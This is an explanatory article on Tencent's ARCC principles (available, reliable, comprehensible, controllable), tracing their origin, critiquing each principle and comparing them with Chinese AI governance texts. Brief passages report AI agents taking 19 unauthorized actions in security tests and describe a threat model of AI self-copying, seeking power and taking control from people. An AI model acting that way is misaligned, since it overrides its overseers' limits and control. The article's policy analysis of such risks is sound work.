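# Tencent's ARCC principles: available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable AI

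## How the four principles came about

ARCC is a set of four principles for artificial intelligence from Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies. The principles are that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable (可用、可靠、可知、可控), and their English initials sound like the word "ark". They began with a speech in Shanghai on 17 September 2018, in which Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma (马化腾), asked people who work on AI four questions. The Tencent Research Institute, the company's policy research body, later turned the questions into principles, translated them into English and wrote the detail under each one.

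A growing number of organizations were publishing lists of AI principles at the time. By December 2018, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu had collected 27 of these lists from universities, governments, non-profits and industry in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*. The collection included Google, Microsoft, IBM and Sony, but no Chinese companies.

### Tencent, Ma and the institute

Tencent, based in Shenzhen, turned twenty in 2018. Ma, its main founder, chairman and chief executive, wrote about the anniversary in the company's social responsibility report for that year, *腾讯二十 向善而行* (2019). He noted that in traditional Chinese culture a person becomes an adult at twenty and takes on larger duties to clan, country and the world.

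Ma said in the Shanghai speech that WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, had reached a billion monthly users, which no Chinese internet product had done before. The figure comes from a Chinese transcript of the speech, which CDA, a group for data analysts, compiled the next day with others from the event (*2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*). Ma also said that Tencent had three AI research laboratories. One of them, YouTu Lab, began in Shanghai and works on computer vision. In 2017 the company had opened its first AI laboratory abroad, in Seattle. Several Shanghai hospitals were trying out Miying, a Tencent system that reads medical images for early signs of cancer.

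Jason Si (司晓), who did most to turn Ma's questions into a framework, came from legal and policy research rather than the laboratories. He was dean of the Tencent Research Institute and also ran the group's departments for public strategy research and legal policy research. According to the biography in an invitation that the institute sent out in November 2018, Si took a doctorate at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, was a visiting scholar at Stanford, and worked for the internet companies NetEase and Xunlei as well as Tencent. He also headed Shenzhen's copyright association. The colleagues in the same invitation had similar backgrounds. One specialised in data protection and telecoms law, another in advertising law and the liability of platforms, and a third in online copyright and unfair competition. Their job was to follow legislation, which partly explains why the later versions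 of ARCC contain so much about users' rights, audits and impact assessments and so little about how to build a model.

### The four questions of September 2018

Ma spoke on the opening morning of the first World AI Conference, a large event organised by the Shanghai authorities. Li Qiang, then the city's Communist Party secretary, had read out a letter of congratulation from Xi Jinping. Jack Ma of Alibaba, Robin Li of Baidu and Lei Jun of Xiaomi were also on the programme. While Ma talked, Tencent's software translated his speech into English on a screen beside the stage, without a human interpreter, and he asked the audience to make allowances for the translation.

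Most of the speech was optimistic. Ma offered three views. The first was that AI is a scientific project that spans countries and disciplines, in which Chinese and American firms complement each other and compete as athletes do at the Olympics. The second was that AI would let Tencent connect people with things and services as well as with each other, increasing the number of connected points from billions to hundreds of billions.

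Only the third view concerned the effects on society. Ma said that AI might become a master key that releases the potential of every earlier technology, and that it would bring unprecedented challenges. As an example, he said criminal groups in China were already using AI to spread computer viruses less visibly and target online fraud more precisely, while Tencent's security team was using AI to track them. Immediately after this warning, he raised the four questions. He introduced them with a stock phrase of Chinese modesty about throwing out a brick to attract jade, which means offering something rough in the hope that others will answer with something better.

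The questions came in this order:

- **Knowable (可知):** can the algorithms of AI become clear, transparent and open to explanation?
- **Controllable (可控):** how can people keep AI from harming the interests of individuals or of humanity as a whole, and must particular human beings still, in the end, take responsibility for the decisions AI makes?
- **Available (可用):** can as many people as possible use AI and share in its benefits, so that no technological divide opens up?
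- **Reliable (可靠):** can AI repair its own flaws fast enough to be truly safe, stable and dependable?

Ma's questions only loosely match his warning. He had just described people misusing AI that works properly, but his questions are mostly about the AI itself: whether anyone can explain it, whether it breaks, and who can get it. The question about reliability comes closest to the warning, because the word Ma used for "flaws" (漏洞) is also the ordinary word for a security hole. Misuse by criminals falls under "controllable" only if harm to people's interests is read broadly.

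The transcript is a third party's work, so it needs checking, and other sources support most of it. Xu (2018) reported the remarks about viruses and fraud on the day Ma spoke, in *Tencent's Pony Ma Calls For New AI Safeguards at Global Industry Forum*, but did not include the four questions. Zhang (2018) included both the master key and the questions in *Business leaders have their say on AI*, a picture feature for China Daily two days later. In that account, Ma asked whether AI "will be known, controlled, available and reliable", the same order as in the transcript. Neither report gives the questions in full. The best check on their wording is an article that a Tencent executive published in Chinese on the news site Huanqiu (2019). It explains the four words in phrases that match the transcript almost exactly, including the one about repairing AI's "own flaws".

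### From questions to an acronym

On 18 September, the day after the speech, the World Economic Forum held a session in Tianjin, *A Global Conversation on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which it had developed in partnership with Tencent. The topic was how a global framework could promote the ethical development of AI.

The next known step is a talk Si gave on 3 December 2018 at a conference on internet law in Shenzhen, hosted by Peking University and Stanford and sponsored by Tencent. The programme, *The 7th Peking-Stanford University Internet Law and Public Policy Conference 2018*, lists Si for fifteen minutes on a late-morning panel about AI policy, governance and ethics, but gives no title for his talk. The panel covered driverless cars, medical AI and ethical principles for AI. The following year TechNode, an English-language site about Chinese technology, described the talk as the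 most comprehensive public discussion of AI principles to have come out of China, but said Si had not gone into enough detail to persuade a reasonable sceptic. Neither the programme nor TechNode's description uses the acronym, so it is unclear whether Si said "ARCC" in Shenzhen. Given TechNode's description, he probably had much of the later framework ready by then.

ARCC was in print by 13 May 2019, when TechNode reprinted Si's World Economic Forum article, *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* (2019). Where the article first spells out the acronym, the third word is "comprehensive" instead of "comprehensible", and the reprint repeats the error. The article's main examples are driverless cars and medical imaging, which were among the December panel's topics. Si also names two Western forerunners: the Asilomar AI Principles, which the US-based Future of Life Institute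 issued in 2017, and the ethics standards and certification programme of the engineers' association IEEE.

In Chinese, all four words begin with 可, which works much like the English ending "-able". Translation loses this link. The acronym makes up for it, but required changing Ma's order, which was knowable, controllable, available, reliable. With "knowable" rendered as "comprehensible", that would give CCAR in English. To get something that sounds like a word, Si had to move "available" from third place to first and "reliable" from last to second, which left the two questions Ma had begun with at the end. The published order, with wide access first and human control last, is therefore not evidence of a ranking.

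The Huanqiu article lists the four principles in Ma's order, then states that their English initials happen to spell ARCC, which they do not in that order. In the same passage, the author plays on the acronym, hoping that AI will become an ark to protect humanity's sustainable development. The author had just spoken at an AI summit in Dubai, which suggests that it was Seng Yee Lau, a senior executive vice president who gave Tencent's keynote there. *Use of technology must be responsible, benefit the people* (Lau, 2019), the full English text of the Dubai speech, contains neither the acronym nor the ark. It does record that Ma, as a delegate to China's legislature, had called in March 2019 for more attention to the ethics of technology.

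Si explains the ark in an English outline on the Tencent Research Institute's website. Just as Noah's Ark preserved "the fire of human civilization", Si writes, AI needs an "ethical ark" to secure its healthy development. The comparison is odd in one respect, since Noah's Ark saved only a few people, while the first of the four principles is that AI should reach as many people as possible. Si seems to have meant the ark only as an image of safe passage.

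The outline is undated, but it was probably written in the months around Si's article of May 2019, and either could have come first. Its "reliable" principle requires digital, physical and "political" security, as Si's article does, while the institute's slides of April 2020 replace "political" with "social". The outline and the article also both end with a scale of rules that runs from social conventions to international law.

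Those slides, *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), are the latest of these versions. They keep the order, the acronym and the ark, and place ARCC in a wider scheme for "rebuilding trust in digital society", alongside the happiness of individuals and the sustainability of society. They don't mention Ma or Si by name.

| Date | Version | Form | Order | Acronym | Ark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2018 | Ma's speech in Shanghai | Questions | Knowable, controllable, available, reliable | No | No |
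| 3 December 2018 | Si's talk in Shenzhen | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| By 13 May 2019 | Si's article for the World Economic Forum | Principles | Available, reliable, comprehensible, controllable | Yes | No |
| About May 2019 | Article on Huanqiu | Features of an ideal AI | Ma's order | Yes | Yes |
| Undated, probably 2019 | The institute's English outline | Principles | As in Si's article | Yes | Yes |
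| April 2020 | The institute's slides | Principles | As in Si's article | Yes | Yes |

The change of form matters more than the change of order. In three of his four questions, Ma asked whether something was possible at all, and an honest answer in 2018 could have been no. The algorithms of a deep neural network, for example, might never become clear enough to explain. The Huanqiu article rephrases each question as a hope, so "knowable" expresses the wish that algorithms may become transparent. The outline and the slides use "should" and no longer express doubt. An engineer can answer a question about feasibility with evidence, but a principle has to bind somebody, and the ARCC headings ("AI should be reliable") name only the technology. Ma's question about responsibility was the last to be answered. A line stating that humans take responsibility for AI appears in the 2020 slides but not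 in the outline.

### Authorship and date

Si writes that Ma proposed ARCC, "an ethical framework for AI governance", in late 2018. This gives Ma too much credit and is vague about the date. On 17 September, Ma put forward four Chinese adjectives, each with a question or two attached. The institute is more exact in its outline, which says that Ma "proposed" that AI needs to have the four qualities and that Si "translated and elaborated" them as ARCC, though even this turns Ma's questions into a proposal. Si and the institute therefore produced the English names, the order, the acronym, the ark and nearly all the detail between the autumn of 2018 and the spring of 2020. If Si meant something more specific than September by "late 2018", it may have been the talk in December.

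The institute may also have contributed to Ma's questions. Its job was policy research for the company, and a joint session on AI ethics with the World Economic Forum takes time to prepare. However, no published version mentions such a role, and the four words are still credited to Ma. He continued to speak about the subject. *AI Needs Global Control, Geopolitical Spats Must Be Overcome* (Qiu, 2019) reports that at the same conference in August 2019 he called for global governance of AI and for cooperation despite trade disputes.

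It is harder to tell from surveys of the time whether Tencent had an earlier set of principles. Tencent's absence from the collection by Zeng and colleagues is weak evidence, because Baidu is missing too, although Robin Li had talked publicly about Baidu's principles in May 2018. The three researchers included only documents that set out principles explicitly, item by item, so a few questions near the end of a speech would probably not have qualified. After the Beijing AI Principles came out on 28 May 2019, TechNode wrote that neither Baidu nor Tencent had published its principles. This was already out of date for Tencent, because TechNode had itself published Si's article, which gave all four principles in English, two weeks earlier.

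## What each of the four principles asks for

The Tencent Research Institute's English outline lists four or five points under each principle, most of them a heading and a single line. The institute's April 2020 slides repeat nearly all of them. There are fewer examples, and most come from Si's World Economic Forum article. The points are mainly goals, so a developer would have to work out how to meet them and sometimes what they mean.

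Many of the changes between the outline and the slides are slight:

| Principle | Outline | Slides |
|---|---|---|
| Available | "Ethical board" among the safeguards against bias | "Ethical review" |
| Available | Ethics by design comes under fairness | Ethics by design has a slide of its own |
| Comprehensible | Calls for algorithmic audits here and under fairness | Calls for them only under fairness |
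| Comprehensible | People can challenge AI "decisions" | People can challenge "actions and decisions" |
| Comprehensible | "Relief" for victims | "Relief and remedy" |
| Controllable | "Precautionary principle" | "Precautionary measures" |

Replacing "board" with "review" makes the text slightly less strict, because a board is a standing body with members, while one person could do a review in an afternoon.

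### Available

The institute kept Ma's point about reaching as many people as possible, and added respect for people, AI that supports human work, and fairness.

Si's article says AI should reach people in developing areas, the elderly and the disabled. A developer might respond with cheaper versions, screens that people with poor sight can use, or software that runs on old phones. But neither Si nor the institute sets a target. Almost any number could count as "as many people as possible", because a company can always say it could not have reached more people at the price. Lau did, however, tell the Dubai audience that Tencent had received a UNESCO prize in December 2018 for the digital empowerment of people with disabilities.

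In the institute's outline, the point about respect lists "human dignity, rights and freedoms, and cultural diversity". It is largely borrowed from Principle 11 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which has the same four items in the same order. Si acknowledges Asilomar as a forerunner in general terms, but the outline doesn't credit it for this line. The line also has no guidance for developers when the four items conflict, for example when a local custom denies some people a right.

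On work, the institute holds that AI "can and should enhance human wisdom and creativity" instead of competing with people. Tencent's main example for the whole principle is Miying, its medical image reader. According to the transcript of Ma's speech, Miying covered cancers of the oesophagus, cervix, lung and breast, and Ma expected Tencent's medical AI to raise standards in primary-level hospitals and save health insurance money. Si wrote the following year that Miying was assisting radiologists in hundreds of local hospitals, had analysed billions of images and had detected hundreds of thousands of high-risk cases. It refers these cases to specialists, so a doctor still makes the diagnosis. Lau went further and argued that AI might bring villages medical resources as good as those of top city hospitals.

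Si's figures measure scale but not access, because they don't show how many of the patients lived where specialists are scarce. Lau also gave accuracy rates of 96.93 percent for locating colorectal polyps and 97.20 percent for diagnosing "glandular cancer", but accuracy alone can mislead. If one patient in a hundred has cancer, a program that clears everyone is 99 percent accurate even though it misses every cancer.

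The institute's outline gives the most detail on fairness. It calls for data that are accurate, up to date, complete, relevant, unbiased and representative, and for technical measures to find and remove bias. It labels this approach "ethics by design", which means building ethical requirements into a system during development. The institute also suggests checks, including impact assessments, quality reviews and audits.

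Si argues that AI should serve humanity as a whole and not some people at the expense of the rest, then links fairness to availability in one sentence, "an available AI is a fair AI". The link makes sense for some products. A screening program that misses more lung tumours in women than in men is in effect less available to women. But the link doesn't fit a risk-assessment tool used in American courts, which Si includes in a list of AI failures. Critics alleged that the tool was biased against African Americans, which is not a problem of access. Fairness probably comes under "available" because Ma had already supplied the four words and none of them meant "fair". A Chinese expert group that could choose its own headings put fairness and justice second in its list, in DigiChina's translation.

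The institute doesn't define fairness either, and the definition chosen affects what a developer has to build. A bank's model could approve the same share of applicants from two groups. Or it could give reliable payers the same chance of approval in both groups, and do the same for unreliable payers. If one group has a larger share of reliable payers, a model that can distinguish them from unreliable payers cannot do both. A developer could therefore satisfy ARCC under one definition of fairness but not the other.

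### Reliable

The Huanqiu article keeps Ma's idea that AI might repair its own flaws and adds the security of data and products, but the institute drops the idea of self-repair. In the institute's outline, developers are responsible for reliability and must put systems through "vigorous test and validation" (presumably "rigorous") until they meet "reasonable expectations of performance". Systems must also withstand "cyberattacks and other unintended consequences", an odd phrase because cyberattacks are intentional.

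Tencent's example is driving. Si reports that the company was developing a Level 3 system, which drives itself in certain conditions but needs a person to take over when alerted. Tencent had a licence to test its cars on public roads in Shenzhen, and had driven them more than a thousand kilometres on a closed site before getting it. One car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers a thousand kilometres in twenty hours, and serious crashes are far too rare for so short a test to show how often they would happen. The distance also doesn't show how often a human had to step in. The licence is better evidence of reliability because it came from outside the company. ARCC doesn't call for outside approval, and Si noted that standards for certifying commercial driverless cars did not yet exist.

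This principle also covers privacy. Si mentions companies that train AI on personal data without the users' consent. Developers should meet privacy requirements, prevent the abuse of data and practise privacy by design, which means protecting personal data from the first stages of development. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a similar duty. The marketing site WARC reported that Lau told the Financial Times the regulation had been "a huge inspiration" for Tencent. Privacy is probably the easiest part of "reliable" to check, because there is law to check it against, although the institute doesn't specify which country's law.

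#### "Political" security

Neither Si's article nor the outline defines the digital, physical and "political" security that AI should ensure. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) had already divided the threats from AI into the same three domains, in the same order. The digital domain covers cyberattacks, including attacks on AI systems through misleading inputs or corrupted training data. The physical domain includes drone attacks and the sabotage of driverless cars. The political domain covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and deception such as manipulated video, and Brundage and colleagues thought these dangers were greatest in authoritarian states. Si doesn't cite the paper, but the terms probably came from it, directly or indirectly, since Si adds that the three kinds of security matter "especially around privacy" and the paper includes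 invasion of privacy among the political threats.

Political security has another meaning in Chinese official usage. Article 3 of China's national security law makes it the foundation of national security, according to DigiChina's English translation, *National Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2015). Covington's *China Passes New National Security Law* (2015), a law firm's note, identifies Articles 15 and 16 as dealing with political security. Article 15 commits the state to Communist Party leadership and to preventing and punishing subversion, separatism and the theft of state secrets. Article 16 concerns the people's interests, lives and property.

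These two meanings can conflict. A program that searches private messages for signs of dissent is a threat to political security in Brundage and colleagues' sense, because it is surveillance. Under Article 15, the same program could count as protecting political security. A Tencent developer could not tell from the outline which meaning to follow.

The institute doesn't explain why its slides replace "political" with "social". It may have wanted to avoid ambiguity for foreign readers, since the slides were posted on the wiki of LF AI, an open-source foundation with members in many countries. It may also have thought "social" better described the harm done by propaganda and deception. But "social" has its own official meaning too. Article 3 lists social security separately from political security, and Article 29 groups it with public security and the handling of "social contradictions", in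 DigiChina's translation.

### Comprehensible

Si acknowledges that it is hard to explain what an AI system does. The layers between the input and the output of a deep neural network make it impenetrable even to its developers, and after a car crash it might take years to find out what went wrong. The institute therefore asks for less than the transparent algorithms in Ma's question. Developers should explain the decisions that AI makes or helps to make, but need not open up the technology. According to the institute's slides, users should get an explanation "rather than the complete detailed algorithm".

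How much a company discloses should depend on who is asking, an idea the institute calls differential transparency. Si says regulators need deep technical knowledge, while users may not care about the algorithm but should get explanations they can easily follow. A bank that uses AI to judge loan applications might give its regulator the model and test results, and tell a rejected applicant which facts counted against the application.

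In the outline, companies may also take into account intellectual property, the technical features of the system and how much the audience understands. The slides add data privacy and the safety of the application. Each of these can be a fair reason to hold something back, but the institute sets no minimum that a company must always disclose. Explanations are due only "where appropriate", which in practice leaves the decision to the company. Si, however, writes that AI development "should not be a secret undertaking by commercial companies" and wants them to be obliged to tell customers about a system's purpose, function, limitations and impact.

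Zeng and colleagues pointed out that people want transparency for different purposes, such as checking that a decision was fair or making a system safer and easier to trace and control. Most of the lists they studied kept to one purpose or mixed them up, but Asilomar has separate principles for court decisions and for failures. ARCC leans toward fairness to individuals. It contains no duty to establish the cause of an accident, even though Si's own example is a car crash. Asilomar's principle on failures is only one line, but it includes that duty. In the Future of Life Institute's wording, if an AI system causes harm, "it should be possible to ascertain why".

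Under the rest of the principle, people should be able to find out what a system does, challenge its decisions and obtain relief if it harms them. The institute calls the right to know "informational self-determination", a term from German constitutional law. These rights are the most practical part of "comprehensible" because people outside the company can use them. Someone who complains and gets no answer has evidence that the company is not keeping to the principle. The institute does not say who would hear the complaint, how quickly, or who would pay.

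It also lists freedom of expression and information among the rights to respect, but Tencent cannot guarantee that freedom by itself. WARC noted that Chinese authorities often demanded that WeChat censor posts they considered politically sensitive. Si offers no Tencent product as an example of explainable AI.

### Controllable

The institute's outline devotes about 60 words to control, less than half as many as to comprehensibility. Under the heading "effective control by humans", the institute gives only an instruction to avoid endangering individuals or the human species. Following this instruction does not guarantee control, because a system can be harmless for years without anyone being able to control it. Wang and Liu's *How is “Trust” Between Humans and Machines Possible?* uses a fuller standard, "meaningful human control", which requires that the system's behaviour respond to human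 values and moral reasons, and that people be able to trace responsibility for what it does.

Ma had asked about the responsibility of particular human beings (具体的人), and the Huanqiu article expresses the hope of settling who they are. The institute's slides add the line "Human takes responsibility for AI" to the outline, which makes humans responsible but doesn't specify which ones. If a driverless car crashed, that line would not help a court decide whether the passenger, the manufacturer or the programmer was responsible.

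Under "risk control", the benefits of AI must "substantially outweigh the controllable risks". Taken literally, this leaves out risks that nobody can control. A system with large benefits, small controllable risks and a real chance of an uncontrollable disaster would pass. Si uses "potential risks" at the same point, which makes more sense. "Controllable" may therefore be a mistake, though the slides repeat it. The institute also tells developers to define the boundary of AI's use, but doesn't name any use that falls outside it.

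The most unusual point is that developers should ensure that any artificial general intelligence (AGI) or artificial superintelligence (ASI) "that may appear in the future serves the interests of humanity". AGI would be as capable as people across most tasks, and ASI would be more capable than people. Most of the 27 lists that Zeng and colleagues collected did not cover AGI or ASI.

The Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles are stricter than ARCC about superintelligence. Principle 23 allows its development only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for the good of humanity "rather than one state or organization". ARCC describes superintelligence as something that appears, without saying who builds it. The Asilomar principles also require strict controls on AI that improves or copies itself, which ARCC does not.

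Si says that human beings must "Always" be in charge, and almost immediately advises against letting "worries about the extinction of humanity" hold back the pursuit of a better future through technology. These positions are consistent if control is certain to succeed. If it might fail, keeping humans in charge must sometimes mean stopping, and Si describes no finding that would justify doing so.

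The slides also mention "value-aligned" AI, but they use the term differently from the Asilomar principles, under which the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems should match human values. The slides use it to cover digital wellbeing, fairness, the right to know, and federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place. These have more to do with how companies treat their users than with what an AI system might pursue by itself.

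Nobody could check whether a system is "controllable" from the ARCC text alone, because it doesn't specify who decides, what to measure, which result is too dangerous or what to do when control fails. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025 doesn't specify what to measure either, but it calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable.

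*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) describes controlled cybersecurity tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models, with no known harm. A developer following ARCC could run the same kind of test, but would still have to decide how many unauthorized actions are too many and who should switch the agents off if they exceed that limit.

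## ARCC among Chinese statements on AI governance

Chinese officials were writing about "controllable" AI more than a year before Ma asked his four questions. Ministries, companies and researchers have kept using the word since, though they don't all mean the same thing by it. The table compares ARCC with eight other texts. Only the 2026 review measures give companies duties enforced by penalties.

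| Date | Text | Author | Force | On control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council | Binds ministries and local governments | AI should develop safely, reliably and controllably |
| May 2018 | Four principles | Baidu | Company's own promise | "Safe and controllable" is the highest principle |
| September 2018 to April 2020 | ARCC | Ma, then the Tencent Research Institute | Company's own promise | Effective human control and risk control |
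| 28 May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | Beijing Academy of AI and partners | Voluntary | Developers should make systems more controllable |
| 31 May 2019 | Joint pledge (draft) | AI Industry Alliance | Voluntary | People can supervise a system and take over promptly |
| 17 June 2019 | Governance principles | Expert committee under the science ministry | Advisory | Systems should become more controllable and easier to supervise |
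| September 2021 | Ethical Norms | The same committee | Advisory | People can stop a system at any time |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | National cybersecurity standards committee | Guidance | Developers and users should prevent loss of control |
| March 2026 | Trial ethics review measures | Ten government departments | Binding | Reviewers check that users can control a system and intervene |

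### From the 2017 plan to the 2021 norms

The State Council, China's cabinet, planned to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In the Chinese text of the plan, it instructed provincial governments and ministries to carry it out. Most of the plan concerns research, industry and talent. On risk, the State Council undertook to "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It also called for international research on "robot alienation" (机器人异化) without explaining the term. In Marxist writing, alienation means that people's own creations come to dominate them, so the State Council may have meant machines that escape human control.

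Baidu, China's largest search company, was next. Its chief executive, Robin Li, presented four principles in May 2018 and repeated them at the World AI Conference that September, speaking directly after Ma. In the conference transcript, *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*, the highest principle is that AI must be safe and controllable (安全可控). The other three are that AI should give people more equal access to technology, help them learn and grow instead of replacing them, and bring them more freedom and possibilities. Two of these overlap with what the Tencent Research Institute later put under "available". Unlike Tencent, Baidu ranked its principles, so its engineers would know to put control before wide access if the two conflicted.

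Li didn't explain what control required. Partnership on AI, an international group that Baidu joined as its first Chinese member, described Baidu's work on "safety and controllability" in terms close to ordinary product safety. The group's main example was driverless cars, for which Baidu had published a safety report in July 2018.

Four more Chinese texts had appeared by 2021. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute with government backing, launched 15 principles on 28 May 2019. Peking University, Tsinghua University, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent endorsed them, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles*. Tencent's endorsement came within weeks of Si's article on ARCC. Under the principle on controlling risks, developers should keep improving the reliability and controllability of their systems. The list also encourages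 research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

Three days later the AI Industry Alliance published a draft pledge for comment. A research academy under the industry ministry had led the alliance's founding in 2017, and Tencent was one of its 29 council vice-chairs. The draft contains the clearest standard of control from 2019. In DigiChina's translation, signatories would ensure that a system can be "supervised and promptly taken over by humans" to avoid the effects of losing control of it. They would also make principles such as controllability more measurable and learn to assess them, something the institute never asked Tencent's developers to do. It was unclear whether every member would sign a final version.

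The science ministry's expert committee issued eight principles on 17 June. Under its principle on safety and control, AI systems should gradually become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and people should eventually be able to audit, supervise and trace them. The committee also called for continued research on the risks of "increasingly advanced AI" (DigiChina's translation), but did not name AGI or superintelligence.

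In September 2021 the same committee went further in its Ethical Norms, writing that people should be free to refuse an AI service, to leave an interaction with AI at any time and to stop a system at any time, so that AI always stays under human control. ARCC has no such list. A tester can check whether a stop button works far more easily than whether a system avoids endangering "the human species", in the institute's phrase. But the norms carried no penalties, and the committee didn't address systems that can prevent people from stopping them.

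### What "controllable" means

The pledge and the Ethical Norms use "controllable" to mean that a person can watch what a system does, take over from it or switch it off. The phrase "promptly taken over by humans" fits a passenger grabbing the wheel of a driverless car or an engineer shutting down a program.

Elsewhere, "controllable" means that risks can be managed. The State Council's phrase "controllable development of AI" comes at the end of a sentence about preventing and minimising risk. It refers to the development of AI as a whole, including its effects on jobs, privacy and social stability. A country could manage those effects well even if some of its AI systems were hard to switch off, and the reverse is also possible.

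Officials also use "controllable" for technology that doesn't depend on foreigners, usually in the phrase 自主可控, "independent and controllable". Xi Jinping used it in April 2025, when he told the Politburo that China should build its own system of basic AI hardware and software. A Chinese chip could be fully controllable in this sense and still run a model that nobody can control. The State Council's 2017 plan contains a similar-looking phrase, 自主操控, which DigiChina translates as "autonomous control". It describes machines that steer themselves, which is almost the opposite of human control.

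Lastly, "controllable" can mean **open to state supervision**. The State Council wanted to keep AI development within "the sphere of secure and controllable". The Chinese verb in that sentence (规制) means to regulate, and the next sentence calls for a supervision system that covers the design of algorithms, the development of products and their use. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) shows that much of the later regulation concerned information. It describes Communist Party worries that recommendation algorithms would replace officially approved top stories with personalised ones, which would lead a regulator to judge whether an algorithm is under control by the news it shows people.

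In ARCC, "controllable" mainly means human control. Ma's question was about harm and human responsibility, and the institute's heading is "effective control by humans". The institute's points on risk control add the sense of manageable risk. Nothing in ARCC concerns foreign dependence, and Ma argued in the same speech that Chinese and American companies complement each other. State supervision appears under "comprehensible" instead, as part of differential transparency. Ma used 可控 on its own, whereas Baidu used 安全可控, the compound that officials favour.

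### Whether ARCC was early or influential

ARCC was early for a detailed list from a Chinese company, but its ideas were not new in China. The State Council's plan came fourteen months before Ma's speech, and Baidu's principles came four months before it. The plan contains rough counterparts to all four of Ma's words. It uses "reliable" and "controllable" side by side, includes "availability" among its principles for technical standards, and lists "interpretability" as something to evaluate. In the plan, "availability" probably meant that a system works when someone needs it, whereas Ma was concerned with reaching as many people as possible.

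Ma's question about control also had an official precedent. In January 2018, a government standards institute published a white paper that recommended three ethical considerations for AI. Arcesati (2021), in *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests*, translates them as "human interest", "liability" and "consistency of rights and responsibilities". Ma's question combined the first two eight months later, though this doesn't prove that his speechwriters had read the white paper.

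Arcesati, who studied Chinese AI governance at MERICS, a research institute in Berlin, judged ARCC the most detailed set of principles from any Chinese company up to 2021 and dated it to 2018. Even if ARCC is dated to Si's article of May 2019, it preceded the Beijing AI Principles by two weeks and the expert committee's principles by five.

The committee's list of "transparency, explainability, reliability, and controllability" covers three of Tencent's four ideas. The State Council's plan is a simpler explanation for this overlap than ARCC's influence, though the timing is consistent with both. In the opening paragraph of the Chinese text, the committee says that AI should be 安全可靠可控 (safe, reliable and controllable), and the State Council had used the same three words in the same order in 2017.

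Tencent's most distinctive word, 可知 ("knowable"), is a better test of borrowing from ARCC, because others were less likely to choose it independently. The State Council, the alliance and the ten departments behind the 2026 measures all wrote about AI that is 可解释 ("explainable") instead. Officials may still have borrowed other parts of ARCC, but their choice of word here provides no evidence that they did.

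Tencent had ways to reach the people who wrote these texts. Arcesati reports that Baidu and Tencent both sent proposals on AI ethics to China's leadership, and Ma made one as a legislator in March 2019. The committee collected suggestions online and consulted widely before it published its principles, so Tencent could have contributed. But Arcesati identifies only two company executives among the committee's seven members, and they came from the retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii. Tencent's position in the industry alliance gave it a more direct way to influence the pledge, although 28 other organisations held the same rank.

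Access of this kind shows only that influence was possible. No direct evidence of it is publicly known, such as a submission from Tencent containing the ARCC text, a citation in an official document or a drafter's account of using it. The state could just as well have influenced Tencent, since a company that wants good relations with its regulators has good reason to use their vocabulary.

### From principles to review duties

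China's first binding rules on AI covered information services. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, introduced rules on recommendation algorithms in March 2022 and on deepfakes in January 2023. Singer and Sheehan found many of the provisions, including a duty to spread "positive energy", too vague to enforce. But the rules pushed platforms to let people turn off algorithmic recommendations, a modest, working example of human control.

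The AI Safety Governance Framework was the first official guidance to cover loss of control in the stronger sense. Its first version, from September 2024, describes a risk that future AI could acquire resources and copy itself on its own, seek power, and try to take control from people. This is much more specific than ARCC's line about superintelligence serving humanity, because it describes what the system might do. Version 2.0, from September 2025, adds preventing loss of control to the framework's general principles. The framework is not legally binding, however.

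The industry ministry and nine other departments published the ethics review measures, dated 20 March 2026, on 3 April, as Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported. The measures apply to AI research and development that may put human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development at risk. Companies that do such work must set up an ethics committee with experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. At least five members must attend a full review meeting.

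A project leader has to give the committee the planned algorithms, the sources of the data, an assessment of the risks and an emergency plan. The committee normally decides within 30 days. On control, according to the Chinese text of the measures, it checks three things:

- whether the system is robust enough to cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference
- whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation
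- whether the developers have plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies

The committee normally reviews an approved project again within twelve months, and can suspend or end it. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) compares this to the regulation of medicines. The measures settle who decides and what can happen when control fails, both of which ARCC left open. They still don't set a threshold for approval. The committee also belongs to the company whose projects it judges. The company must protect the committee's independence, but members may still find it hard to stop an important product.

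The departments weakened some of this between the draft of August 2025 and the final text. The draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), required applicants to assess the risks of "intended use, misuse, and abuse". The final version mentions only the expected uses, even though Ma had warned in 2018 about criminal misuse. The draft also required developers to be able to take remedial measures in an emergency. Under the final text, reviewers ask whether there is a plan, which is easier to write than to prove effective.

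The phrase "loss of control" (失控) does not occur in the final measures. The nearest they come is a second review, by outside experts whom the government organises, for projects on a special list. The trade newspaper 中国电子报 gives three types:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
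- highly autonomous decision systems for situations with risks to safety or health

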